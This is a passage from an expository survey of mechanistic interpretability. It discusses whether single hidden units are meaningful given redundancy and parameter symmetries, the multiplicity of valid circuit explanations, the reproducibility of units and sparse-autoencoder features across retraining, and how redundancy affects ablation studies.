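Some researchers have concluded that single units are the wrong parts to interpret and that flat directions can help find better ones. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues addressed, among other problems, the case where a layer's activations always satisfy a linear relation on the data. The weights of later units can then change in certain combinations without changing the network's output on that data, so the individual weights have little meaning. They proposed a new set of axes for each layer, the interaction basis, which leaves out directions along which the activations don't vary or that don't affect later layers.

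A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested a version of the method on small networks for modular arithmetic and image classification. The new axes interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation. In language models, the method did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability. Removing directions that don't matter does not determine how to divide up the rest, and a superposed layer may have more concepts than directions.

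Parameter decomposition, which members of the same group introduced in 2025, splits the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues write the network's full list of parameters as a sum of components, $\theta=\sum_cP_c$, and train the components to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original network, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be simple, which in practice means that its weight matrices have low rank. Removing a component that an input doesn't need should leave the output on that input almost unchanged. This requirement is stricter than flatness, because removal is a large step and flatness only guarantees that small steps have little effect.

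In principle, this handles exact redundancy well. Twin units have identical rows in the incoming weight matrix, and two identical rows form a matrix of rank one, so both twins fit into one simple component. The same holds for two units that cancel each other, and a component that contains both can be removed on every input. But the training procedure may not find these groupings.

Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including one with superposition, but their method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and removes random amounts of the pieces that an input supposedly doesn't need. The test networks were only slightly larger, and most of them had a correct answer known in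 advance, which a language model doesn't have. The decomposition also still starts from one particular set of parameters, so two networks that compute the same function could be split into different components.

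## Whether several equally good explanations make a reading ill-defined

The fact that different units can compute the same function suggests a general argument against reading single units:

1. A valid reading of a network depends only on what the network computes.
2. Different units can compute the same function.
3. Readings of single units are therefore not valid.

### Testing the premises

The first premise extends a rule that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for inputs. They studied methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. Their rule, implementation invariance, requires a method to give the same result for any two networks that have the same outputs on every input. Training a network with more parameters than its function needs might end at either of two settings that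 compute the same function, and they thought a pixel's credit shouldn't depend on which.

The rule suits claims about inputs, because networks with the same function have the same inputs. Hidden units are part of the implementation, so the rule would automatically exclude claims about them. It would also exclude claims that are plainly true. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two systems for addition modulo $p$ (clock arithmetic with $p$ hours) that give the same answers with the same confidence. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other reuses a single cyclic rule. A stored answer can be changed without affecting the others, whereas changing the rule affects many answers at once.

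One can measure this difference by counting the independent ways each system's predictions can change. An answer consists of $p$ scores, which can change the probabilities in only $p-1$ independent ways. The table has a separate set of scores for each of the $p^2$ pairs, so its predictions can change in $p^2(p-1)$ independent ways, while those of the shared rule can change in only $p-1$. For $p=7$, the counts are 294 and 6. The count depends on which changes one allows, since altering each use of the rule separately would give the table's number. Once that choice is made, there is a fact about which system uses a table, though the function alone doesn't determine it.

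The second premise is always true if the architecture can vary, because anyone can add two units that cancel each other. Within a fixed architecture, it is true only of some networks. The function of an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer determines every unit up to trivial symmetries, but the functions of some minimal deep ReLU networks do not. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that comparisons between brains and artificial networks face the same difficulty, because they also assume that patterns of internal activity reveal the computation.

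Even if both premises held, the conclusion would be too strong, because they rule out only readings that differ between networks with the same function, not readings that are the same for all such networks.

### An interpreter can look inside

The main reply to the argument is that an interpreter has the actual weights and doesn't need to infer them from the function. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this with neuroscience, where nobody can record and alter every cell at will. With an artificial network, only the available computing power limits such experiments. A unit's output weight of 5 is a fact about this network, even if another network divides the weight differently.

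He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out what such access is worth. For any claim about a mechanism, they consider all the mechanisms that would make it false. They define $D^*$ as the information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the closest of these, under the best experimental design. If $D^*=0$, no amount of data can establish the claim. If $D^*$ is positive, a procedure with error probability $\alpha$ that is sure to establish the claim needs at least

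$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average.

One example is a pair of small noisy networks. In the first, four units feed back into one another, and in the second, each unit copies the one before it. Two steps after the input, the outputs of both networks have exactly the same distribution, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that step can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

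Researchers with access to the weights still need experiments, because nobody can run a language model on every prompt. He and colleagues tested 223 claims that a small set of attention heads was enough to carry the answer to a task, in seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them. When they estimated success rates from 100 prompts in GPT-2 models, the estimates supported claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. But certifying that a set of two heads is enough does not show that it is the only such set.

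The reply leaves two difficulties. The first is that a true claim about one network may not hold for another. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to report whether a binary sequence contained an odd number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. They then searched each network for the smallest set of units that carried this information, meaning that copying the set's activations from another sequence changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Compression can have a similar effect. If it merges twins with output weights of 5 and −3 into one unit with a weight of 2, the claim that one unit subtracts from the output no longer applies to any unit. The claims are still true of the original networks, so this difficulty limits their scope but does not make them ill-defined.

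The second difficulty is more serious, because it concerns a single network whose weights are fixed.

### Thousands of explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated this question in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to specify a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, the units that computed them, and the activations that counted as 0 and 1.

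The study tested the two strategies that researchers commonly use. The first begins with a circuit, a part of the network that still computes XOR when everything else is removed. Each unit in the circuit must then have a gate whose values match the unit's activations on the test inputs. The second begins with a logical formula for XOR and looks for units that hold its intermediate results. A candidate passes only if patching these units always affects the output as the formula predicts.

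In the example network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 in total. The second strategy found 159 ways to place just two formulas in the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

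The problem remained in a network with two layers of 128 units that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a stronger form of the problem for language models, in which two circuits reproduce the same behaviour but have little overlap.

These numbers overstate the disagreement, however. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every interpretation of one circuit, and many differ only in how they divide up the same activations. Take a unit $p$ in the first hidden layer. Some interpretations label it NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, with a threshold of −0.003. Others label it NOR, which is 1 only when neither input is 1, with a threshold of 0.321. Both can fit only if the activation has three levels:

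| Number of inputs equal to 1 | Activation of $p$ | Value as NAND | Value as NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The unit has a definite response. Its activation falls as more inputs are switched on. This response appears to have two incompatible readings only because explanations were limited to yes-or-no gates.

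The second strategy found four formulas that fit this network, out of 56 candidates. Two of them are

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big).$$

By De Morgan's law, these describe the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps. The other two add an unnecessary step. Each formula fits in two or four places, partly because $p$ and another first-layer unit can both represent OR, so either can replace the other. This is ordinary redundancy, though Méloux and colleagues count each placement as a separate explanation. In every placement, $p$ represents OR or its negation, so the interventions on the full network rule out the NAND label that the circuit tests allowed. The explanations of other networks might not reduce so neatly.

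### Tests that are too weak and maps that are too free

The number of explanations depends on the test used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Keeping either unit alone reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring smaller explanations makes matters worse, because it rules out the correct account, which mentions both units, and leaves the two single-unit accounts tied because they are symmetric.

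An intervention resolves the ambiguity. If we set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0. The same test on $B$ eliminates the explanation that mentions only $A$. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly. In a large network, though, the interventions that separate the candidates may be hard to find.

Interventions don't help if the map between activations and explanation can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such a map can align any algorithm perfectly with any deep network. In its experiments, near-perfect alignment was possible even in networks with random weights. One condition is that every layer distinguishes between all inputs. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm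 itself.

Philosophers faced this problem earlier. Geiger and colleagues recount that, under early theories, a physical system implemented a computation whenever some mapping matched their states and transitions, and that critics argued this made implementation trivial.

Readings of single units are relatively safe from this objection, because they use one activation at a time and so the map can do little computation of its own. But a map this restricted can miss what units represent jointly. Geiger and colleagues describe a ReLU network in which two units compute $[x_1-x_2]_+$ and $[x_2-x_1]_+$. Their activations are equal exactly when $x_1=x_2$, so the pair represents whether the two inputs match. Neither unit represents this alone. The first, for example, is also zero whenever $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$.

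### Whether two models share an explanation

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing among explanations by asking whether two models share an interpretation, without specifying it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's internal activations into another's. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two models probably share an interpretation.

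Their score, called congruity, comes from $n$ rounds with two comparisons each. If $s$ is the number of comparisons in which a model's own variant is at least as similar to it as the other model is, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

It is 0 if a model's own variant always wins, and 1 if it wins half the time.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four that sort the list and two that count. They generated 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

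They also compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. Congruity scores matched these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this pattern held more widely, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

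This would not make readings of single units well-defined, because a linear map can mix units freely. The two versions of the always-active pair in the fur and wheels example would count as identical, even though only one contains a unit that responds mainly to fur. The score also depends on which components the researchers change to make the variants. Sun and Toneva also acknowledge that knowing two models are equivalent does not tell us what the interpretation is.

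### What to report when several explanations fit

One option is to accept several explanations if each is useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison works only if the explanations agree wherever someone will rely on them. In the example with $A$ and $B$, two explanations agree on every ordinary input but predict different results when an experimenter changes a unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends stating which questions an explanation should answer and reporting all the explanations that answer them equally well. Someone who believes only one algorithm is the true one still needs evidence that rules out the others.

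Another option is to add criteria. Simplicity can remove needless steps, but it could not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and with $A$ and $B$ it removes the right one. Further interventions do better than simplicity when they test predictions on which the candidates differ. A comparison with random networks can expose explanations that fit those networks about as well. For example, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

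A third option is to report only what all equivalent implementations share. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, this means reading matching units as a group, because the function determines the group's total output weight but not each unit's share. The twins together contribute $2\tanh x$ whether their output weights are (1, 1) or (5, −3), so their combined contribution is well defined but each twin's share is not.

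The same approach gives a usable reading of the always-active pair. The two versions differ in what each hidden unit responds to, but in both, the pair raises the animal score by 3 per unit of fur and by 1 per unit of wheels. More generally, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the final layers of any two models with the same behaviour are related by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. If a linear probe can read a concept from one, a suitable probe can read it from the other, though different units may carry it. The interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues has a similar aim for layers in general.

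In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that also ends with a search for invariants. Researchers should first treat their choice of object, whether a unit, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They should then find out whether the network uses the information the object carries, what role the object plays and how the roles fit together. Finally, they should check what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and change the object if something else is more stable.

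Redundancy can be part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. This suggests that the two sides are coupled and can partly replace each other, so an explanation that picked one side would have missed how the system works.

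Which properties are invariant depends on which implementations we compare. If we compare every system that computes the same function, including lookup tables, no claim about hidden units holds for all of them, and we are back to the first premise. If we compare only networks with the same function and architecture, the twins' total output weight stays the same, but its division between them can vary. If we consider only one set of weights, the division is also fixed, and it matters to anyone who wants to change that network because it determines the effect of deleting one twin.

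## Whether the same units return when a network is retrained

Even if researchers interpret a hidden unit accurately, the unit could be an accident of one training run. To check this, they train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and look for units that respond alike in every network.

If two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, Sussmann's theorem guarantees that each hidden unit in one has a counterpart in the other. Deep networks have no such guarantee in general, and retrained copies don't compute quite the same function anyway. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models trained with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged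 sharply. The larger models' predictions then slowly converged again, but the smaller models' did not. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. A unit may therefore lack a counterpart either because the other copy does the same job in another way or because it has learned something different.

### Matching units across copies

The usual procedure for a layer in two copies, A and B, has four steps:

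1. Run both copies on the same inputs and record the activation $a_i$ of every unit in A and $b_j$ of every unit in B.
2. Compute the correlation of every pair,
$$r_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\sigma_j},$$
where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the largest total correlation, $\sum_i r_{i\pi(i)}$. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve quickly.
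4. Count the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold.

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so rescaling a unit doesn't affect the result. If units can also change sign, as tanh units can, one should use the absolute value of $r_{ij}$.

Some studies replace the third step with a simpler rule, which can change the count. Suppose unit A1 has correlations of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has correlations of 0.85 with B1 and 0.30 with B2. The assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total correlation of 1.65. If each unit in A is instead matched to the unit in B it correlates with most, both are matched to B1. If a pair counts only when each unit is the other's strongest match, the only pair is A1 and B1.

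All these rules test whether training favours the neuron basis, which is what a reading of a single unit needs. Suppose A has two uncorrelated units with activations $a$ and $b$ of equal variance, and B has

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The two layers carry the same information, so a measure that ignores rotation, such as canonical correlation analysis, gives them a perfect score. But no unit in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in B. If each unit in B mixed 100 units of A equally, the highest correlation would be 0.1. A high score on such a measure therefore does not show whether individual units return.

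### Shared units in image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier similar to AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. All four had an accuracy of 58.7% to 58.8%. Convolutional layers apply the same detectors at every position in an image, and the researchers treated each detector as one unit. The table shows the share of units in one copy that had a match in another with a correlation above 0.5.

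| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a match | 83% | 63% | 37% | 8% | 25% |

The best pairs matched almost perfectly, and a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave similar results. Some units may have matched poorly because each was allowed only one partner. If one copy uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one of the six must be paired with an unrelated unit.

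Li and colleagues tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in another copy of the network, with a penalty that drove most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each target almost as well as a weighted sum of all 256. Many units with no single counterpart therefore matched a small group of units, which supports interpreting groups rather than individual units. In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Either the copies had learned different features in those layers, or the fitting procedure had failed.

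### Universal units in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a stricter test on five copies each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared each unit in one copy with every unit in the other four, in any layer. They then repeated the comparison after randomly rotating the activations in each layer of the other copies. A unit's score was

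$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j r^{(m)}_{ij}-\max_j\bar r^{(m)}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $r^{(m)}_{ij}$ is its correlation with unit $j$ of copy $m$ and $\bar r^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the same quantity after rotation. The subtraction removes whatever similarity would remain if the individual units had no special status.

They called a unit universal if its score exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In the medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 units (1.3%) passed. The share was 4.2% in the small model and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a different small language model. These figures are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers, because the score is a unit's average correlation minus its rotated baseline. A unit with a baseline of 0.2 therefore needs an average correlation above 0.7 to pass.

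The universal units were unusually easy to interpret. Many responded to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a universal unit that fired most strongly on that letter. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical category or a topic. Universal units were typically inactive, with occasional large activations, as one would expect of units that each detect one specific thing. So if a unit reappears in other copies of the network, that is some evidence that its responses have a simple interpretation.

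Universal units often had near-duplicates within the same network. Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, could encourage this. A unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $v$ has a penalty of $|w|^2+|v|^2$, whereas two identical units that each supply half the output have a combined penalty of $2|w|^2+\tfrac12|v|^2$, which is smaller if $|v|^2>2|w|^2$. But Gurnee and colleagues found few pairs with nearly identical weights. They think it more likely that such units agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones, or that averaging several imperfect detectors reduces errors. Either way, a match between networks may identify a group of similar units without determining which unit in one network corresponds to which in the other.

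The follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that these units appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal from one saved checkpoint to a later one, and that ablating them significantly increases the model's loss.

Larger models have more units in common, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched units between different families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters, counting a pair only if each unit was the other's best match. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many units had three to five times as many matches. The matched units also became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective.

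Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition, in which the most useful concepts get their own units, which different models can share, while less useful concepts are mixed together in ways that vary between models. Their test was harder than retraining in that the families differ in architecture and training data, but easier in that the matching rule sets no minimum correlation. Still, the same rule found very few pairs in untrained networks, so most of the matches are probably not accidental.

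### Joining two networks by reordering their units

Another line of research looks for corresponding units by averaging the weights of two networks. Without matching, this can fail even when the networks are identical apart from the order of their units. Take

$$f(x)=\tanh x_1-\tanh x_2$$

and a copy with its two hidden units swapped. In the average of the two, both output weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs zero on every input. Reordering the units of the copy first would have preserved the function.

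The loss barrier measures how much is lost along the way from one network's parameters $\theta_A$ to another's $\theta_B$:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)-\lambda L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that training usually leads wide networks to solutions with almost no barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered. They proved a version for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. For trained networks, they couldn't search every order, so their evidence was indirect. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers between separately trained networks resembled those between randomly reordered copies of a single network, and reordering the units can always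 remove the barriers between such copies.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives practical ways to find such an order. One is the assignment procedure based on activations, and another compares only the weights. The weight-based method solves an assignment problem for one layer while holding the order of the others fixed, then moves to another layer and repeats until the order stops changing. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard in networks with more than two layers of weights, but this shortcut usually takes seconds or minutes.

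Reordering units removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits, and between sufficiently wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On the larger ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%. It did not remove the barrier between narrower networks, but the search may have missed a suitable order, since even three hidden layers of 512 units have about $10^{3498}$ possible orders. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can join without a barrier, so the result depends on how networks are trained and not just on their architecture.

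Successful joining is only limited evidence that individual units match. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers became small in very wide networks with one hidden layer even without reordering the units, so the averaged network can perform well even when the paired units have little in common.

The pairings may also be inconsistent across more than two copies. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns pairs of networks and doesn't show that one ordering of a network can align it with all the others at once, as one would want for a common catalogue of units. But barriers among three networks shrank as the networks became wider. The study also found that a single reordering can align two networks throughout training, which suggests that the correspondence between their units forms early.

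### Giving each unit a fixed place

In ordinary training, the position in a layer that takes on a given role is random, so researchers have to search all the units to find one unit's counterpart in another run. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) ask when this search becomes unnecessary. They define neuron identifiability as the consistent assignment of features to units across training runs, so that unit 17, for example, has the same role every time. This differs from parameter identifiability, which concerns networks that compute the same function and allows their units to be reordered.

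To favour a consistent assignment, one can build differences between units into the architecture. Bürgin and colleagues study layers in which unit $i$ computes

$$\phi\big((f_i+d_i\odot w_i)\cdot x\big).$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector of fixed weights, the same in every run, $w_i$ contains the trainable weights, and $d_i$ scales each trainable weight or switches it off ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). The theory assumes that the layer's inputs lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace and vary enough to determine a unit's weights within that subspace. It scores each role by the size of the smallest trainable weights that produce it, because training tends to favour small weights.

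The simplest case has every entry of $d_i$ equal to 1. Let $v_i$ be the part of $f_i$ that lies in the input subspace, and $u_i$ the total weights that unit $i$ ends up with there. The cost of its role is then $|u_i-v_i|^2$. If units $i$ and $j$ exchange roles, the total cost changes by

$$|u_j-v_i|^2+|u_i-v_j|^2-|u_i-v_i|^2-|u_j-v_j|^2=2(u_i-u_j)\cdot(v_i-v_j).$$

If the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, $u_i$ is close to $v_i$ and the change is about $2|v_i-v_j|^2$. Swapping roles therefore requires a large change unless the two units have similar fixed weights on the inputs that occur. With random fixed weights and $m$ units, the guaranteed gap between the closest pair shrinks like $m^{-2/k}$. For 64 units, this factor is 1/64 when $k=2$ but about 0.77 when $k=32$, so low-dimensional data leave many units nearly interchangeable.

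Large fixed weights also explain why such networks can be averaged without reordering their units. A ReLU is linear except where it switches on or off. When the fixed weights dominate, corresponding units in two runs switch at nearly the same inputs, so averaging their weights gives nearly the average of their activations.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the fixed weights were large, leaving the units in their original order worked nearly as well as the best matching. Fully connected networks could then be averaged without reordering their units, and residual networks could to some extent. Fixing different weights at zero in each unit was not enough, even though the units were no longer formally interchangeable. On artificial data with 2, 8 and 32 dimensions, averaging two networks lowered training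 accuracy by 46, 16 and 6 percentage points, though each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

A further experiment shows why the data matter. The inputs contained two variables, each copied to between one and ten positions, and each unit could use only a random 15% of its incoming weights. About 15% of units can detect a variable with one copy, but about 80% can detect one with ten, because a unit needs access to only one copy. As expected, averaging the networks without reordering their units worked when there were few copies and failed when there were many.

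If the fixed weights dominate, they largely determine what each unit responds to, so a given unit would have the same role in every run partly because the designer had chosen that role in advance. Bürgin and colleagues also prove that such a network cannot approximate some functions well. Their results don't imply that units in ordinary networks keep the same positions when retrained.

### Whether sparse autoencoders are more repeatable

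Many of the directions found by sparse autoencoders also fail to return when the autoencoder is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Each learned 32,768 directions. They paired the directions using the Hungarian algorithm, once by comparing the weights that detect each direction and once by comparing the weights that write it back. A direction counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. By this measure, 42% were shared. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the directions in a typical one appeared in none of the others. For a larger pair trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

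Many of the unshared directions still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when tested on how well it predicted where the direction was active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a layer's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

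In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a direction stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stability depended strongly on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity. The table compares three types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active directions. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

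| How the autoencoder limits activity | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 64 largest activations | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Learns a threshold for each direction | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Penalises the sum of activations | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

The unstable directions were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. More training reduced the share of unstable directions only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

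These directions rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned similar subspaces in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 of 100 true features pointed in generic directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time. In the plane, the directions varied between runs, and each reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the groups of units in image classifiers, retraining reproduced the space but not the axes within it.

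The 42% and 52% figures for autoencoders can't be compared directly with the 1.3% for units, because the autoencoder studies hold the network fixed and retrain only the autoencoder. The network's own units would score 100% in that test, since they don't change. A fair comparison would retrain the network, fit a new autoencoder to each copy, and match both units and autoencoder directions by their activations on the same text. The studies also use different measures of similarity, a cosine between weights and a correlation between responses.

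### How to interpret a match or a mismatch

If a similar unit appears in many retrained copies of a network, the task and the training method probably favour its role. Chance is an unlikely explanation when the correlation between the matched units is well above the rotated baseline. But copies trained on the same data can all learn that data's quirks, so the task may not require that role. The correlation is also evidence only about what the units respond to, since matched units can have different outgoing weights.

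Two units can be highly correlated and still disagree on rare inputs. For example, both might respond to legal language, but one might also fire on the few texts in a million that describe a particular kind of fraud. This difference would barely affect the correlation, though it might be the difference an auditor cares about. Matching should therefore use inputs that contain enough of the relevant cases.

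A unit with no match in a retrained network can still have a definite role in its own network, where the weights are fixed and researchers can test its responses and effects directly. The retrained network may divide that role among several units, perform it in another layer that the researchers did not search, or lack it altogether. A unit that falls just short of the matching threshold may also have a good partial counterpart. However, an auditor who has labeled a unit in one version of a model can't assume that a retrained version contains the same unit, and the figures for GPT-2 suggest that most units will have no close match.

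## Removing and replacing units: what redundancy does to causal readings

To find out what a hidden unit contributes to the output of its own network, researchers ablate or patch it and measure how the output changes. Let $m(x)$ be the network's margin on input $x$, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of an alternative. The effect of fixing the unit's activation $h$ at a value $a$ is

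$$\Delta(x,a)=m(x)-m(x\mid h:=a).$$

Ablation sets $a$ to zero or to the unit's average, and patching sets it to the unit's value on another input. Researchers call patching "resampling" when they pick the other input at random.

This measurement can understate or overstate the unit's role. Other units respond to the change and may compensate for it, so the effect can be small even if the unit was solely responsible for the output on the original input. The effect also depends on $a$, so an unnatural value can produce a large effect even if the unit carries no information about the input.

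### Two units joined by OR

Take again the units $A$ and $B$ that both copy an input $X$ of 0 or 1, with an output of 1 if either is active. Two ReLUs in the next layer can compute this output as

$$Y=[A+B]_+-[A+B-1]_+.$$

When $X=1$, the interventions give:

| Intervention | $A$ | $B$ | Output $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
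| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an experimenter tests $A$ and $B$ one at a time, restoring each before testing the other, both seem useless, but deleting both destroys the output. If the experimenter permanently deletes $A$ before testing $B$, then $A$ seems useless and $B$ indispensable, and switching the order reverses the result. Averaging over the two orders would give each unit a score of ½, but this is only a convention for dividing the credit.

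Duplication alone doesn't hide a unit's role. When the output is the sum $A+B$, as it is for tanh twins with equal output weights, removing either unit halves it. In the OR network, the role is hidden because the output has saturated, so raising $A+B$ from 1 to 2 makes no difference.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define two quantities that help to separate what a unit knows from what the output would lose without it. Let $I(X_i;Y)$ be the mutual information between unit $i$ and the output, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and let $X_{-i}$ stand for all the units except $i$. Then

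$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}.$$

For a typical piece of information about $Y$, $\bar r$ is the number of units that can each supply it alone, and $\bar v$ is the number of units whose loss would destroy it. Three exact copies of $Y$ have $\bar r=3$ and $\bar v=0$. If $Y$ is 1 when an odd number of three independent units are 1, then $\bar r=0$ because no unit alone gives any information about $Y$, and $\bar v=3$ because losing any one unit destroys all of it.

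Gutknecht and colleagues also describe information that any two of three units supply together but no single unit supplies alone. Both counts are then zero, so an analyst could read and remove each unit separately without detecting this information. Testing pairs would reveal this case and the OR network, but a layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, and the test would still miss a unit with two backups.

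### Selective units in image classifiers

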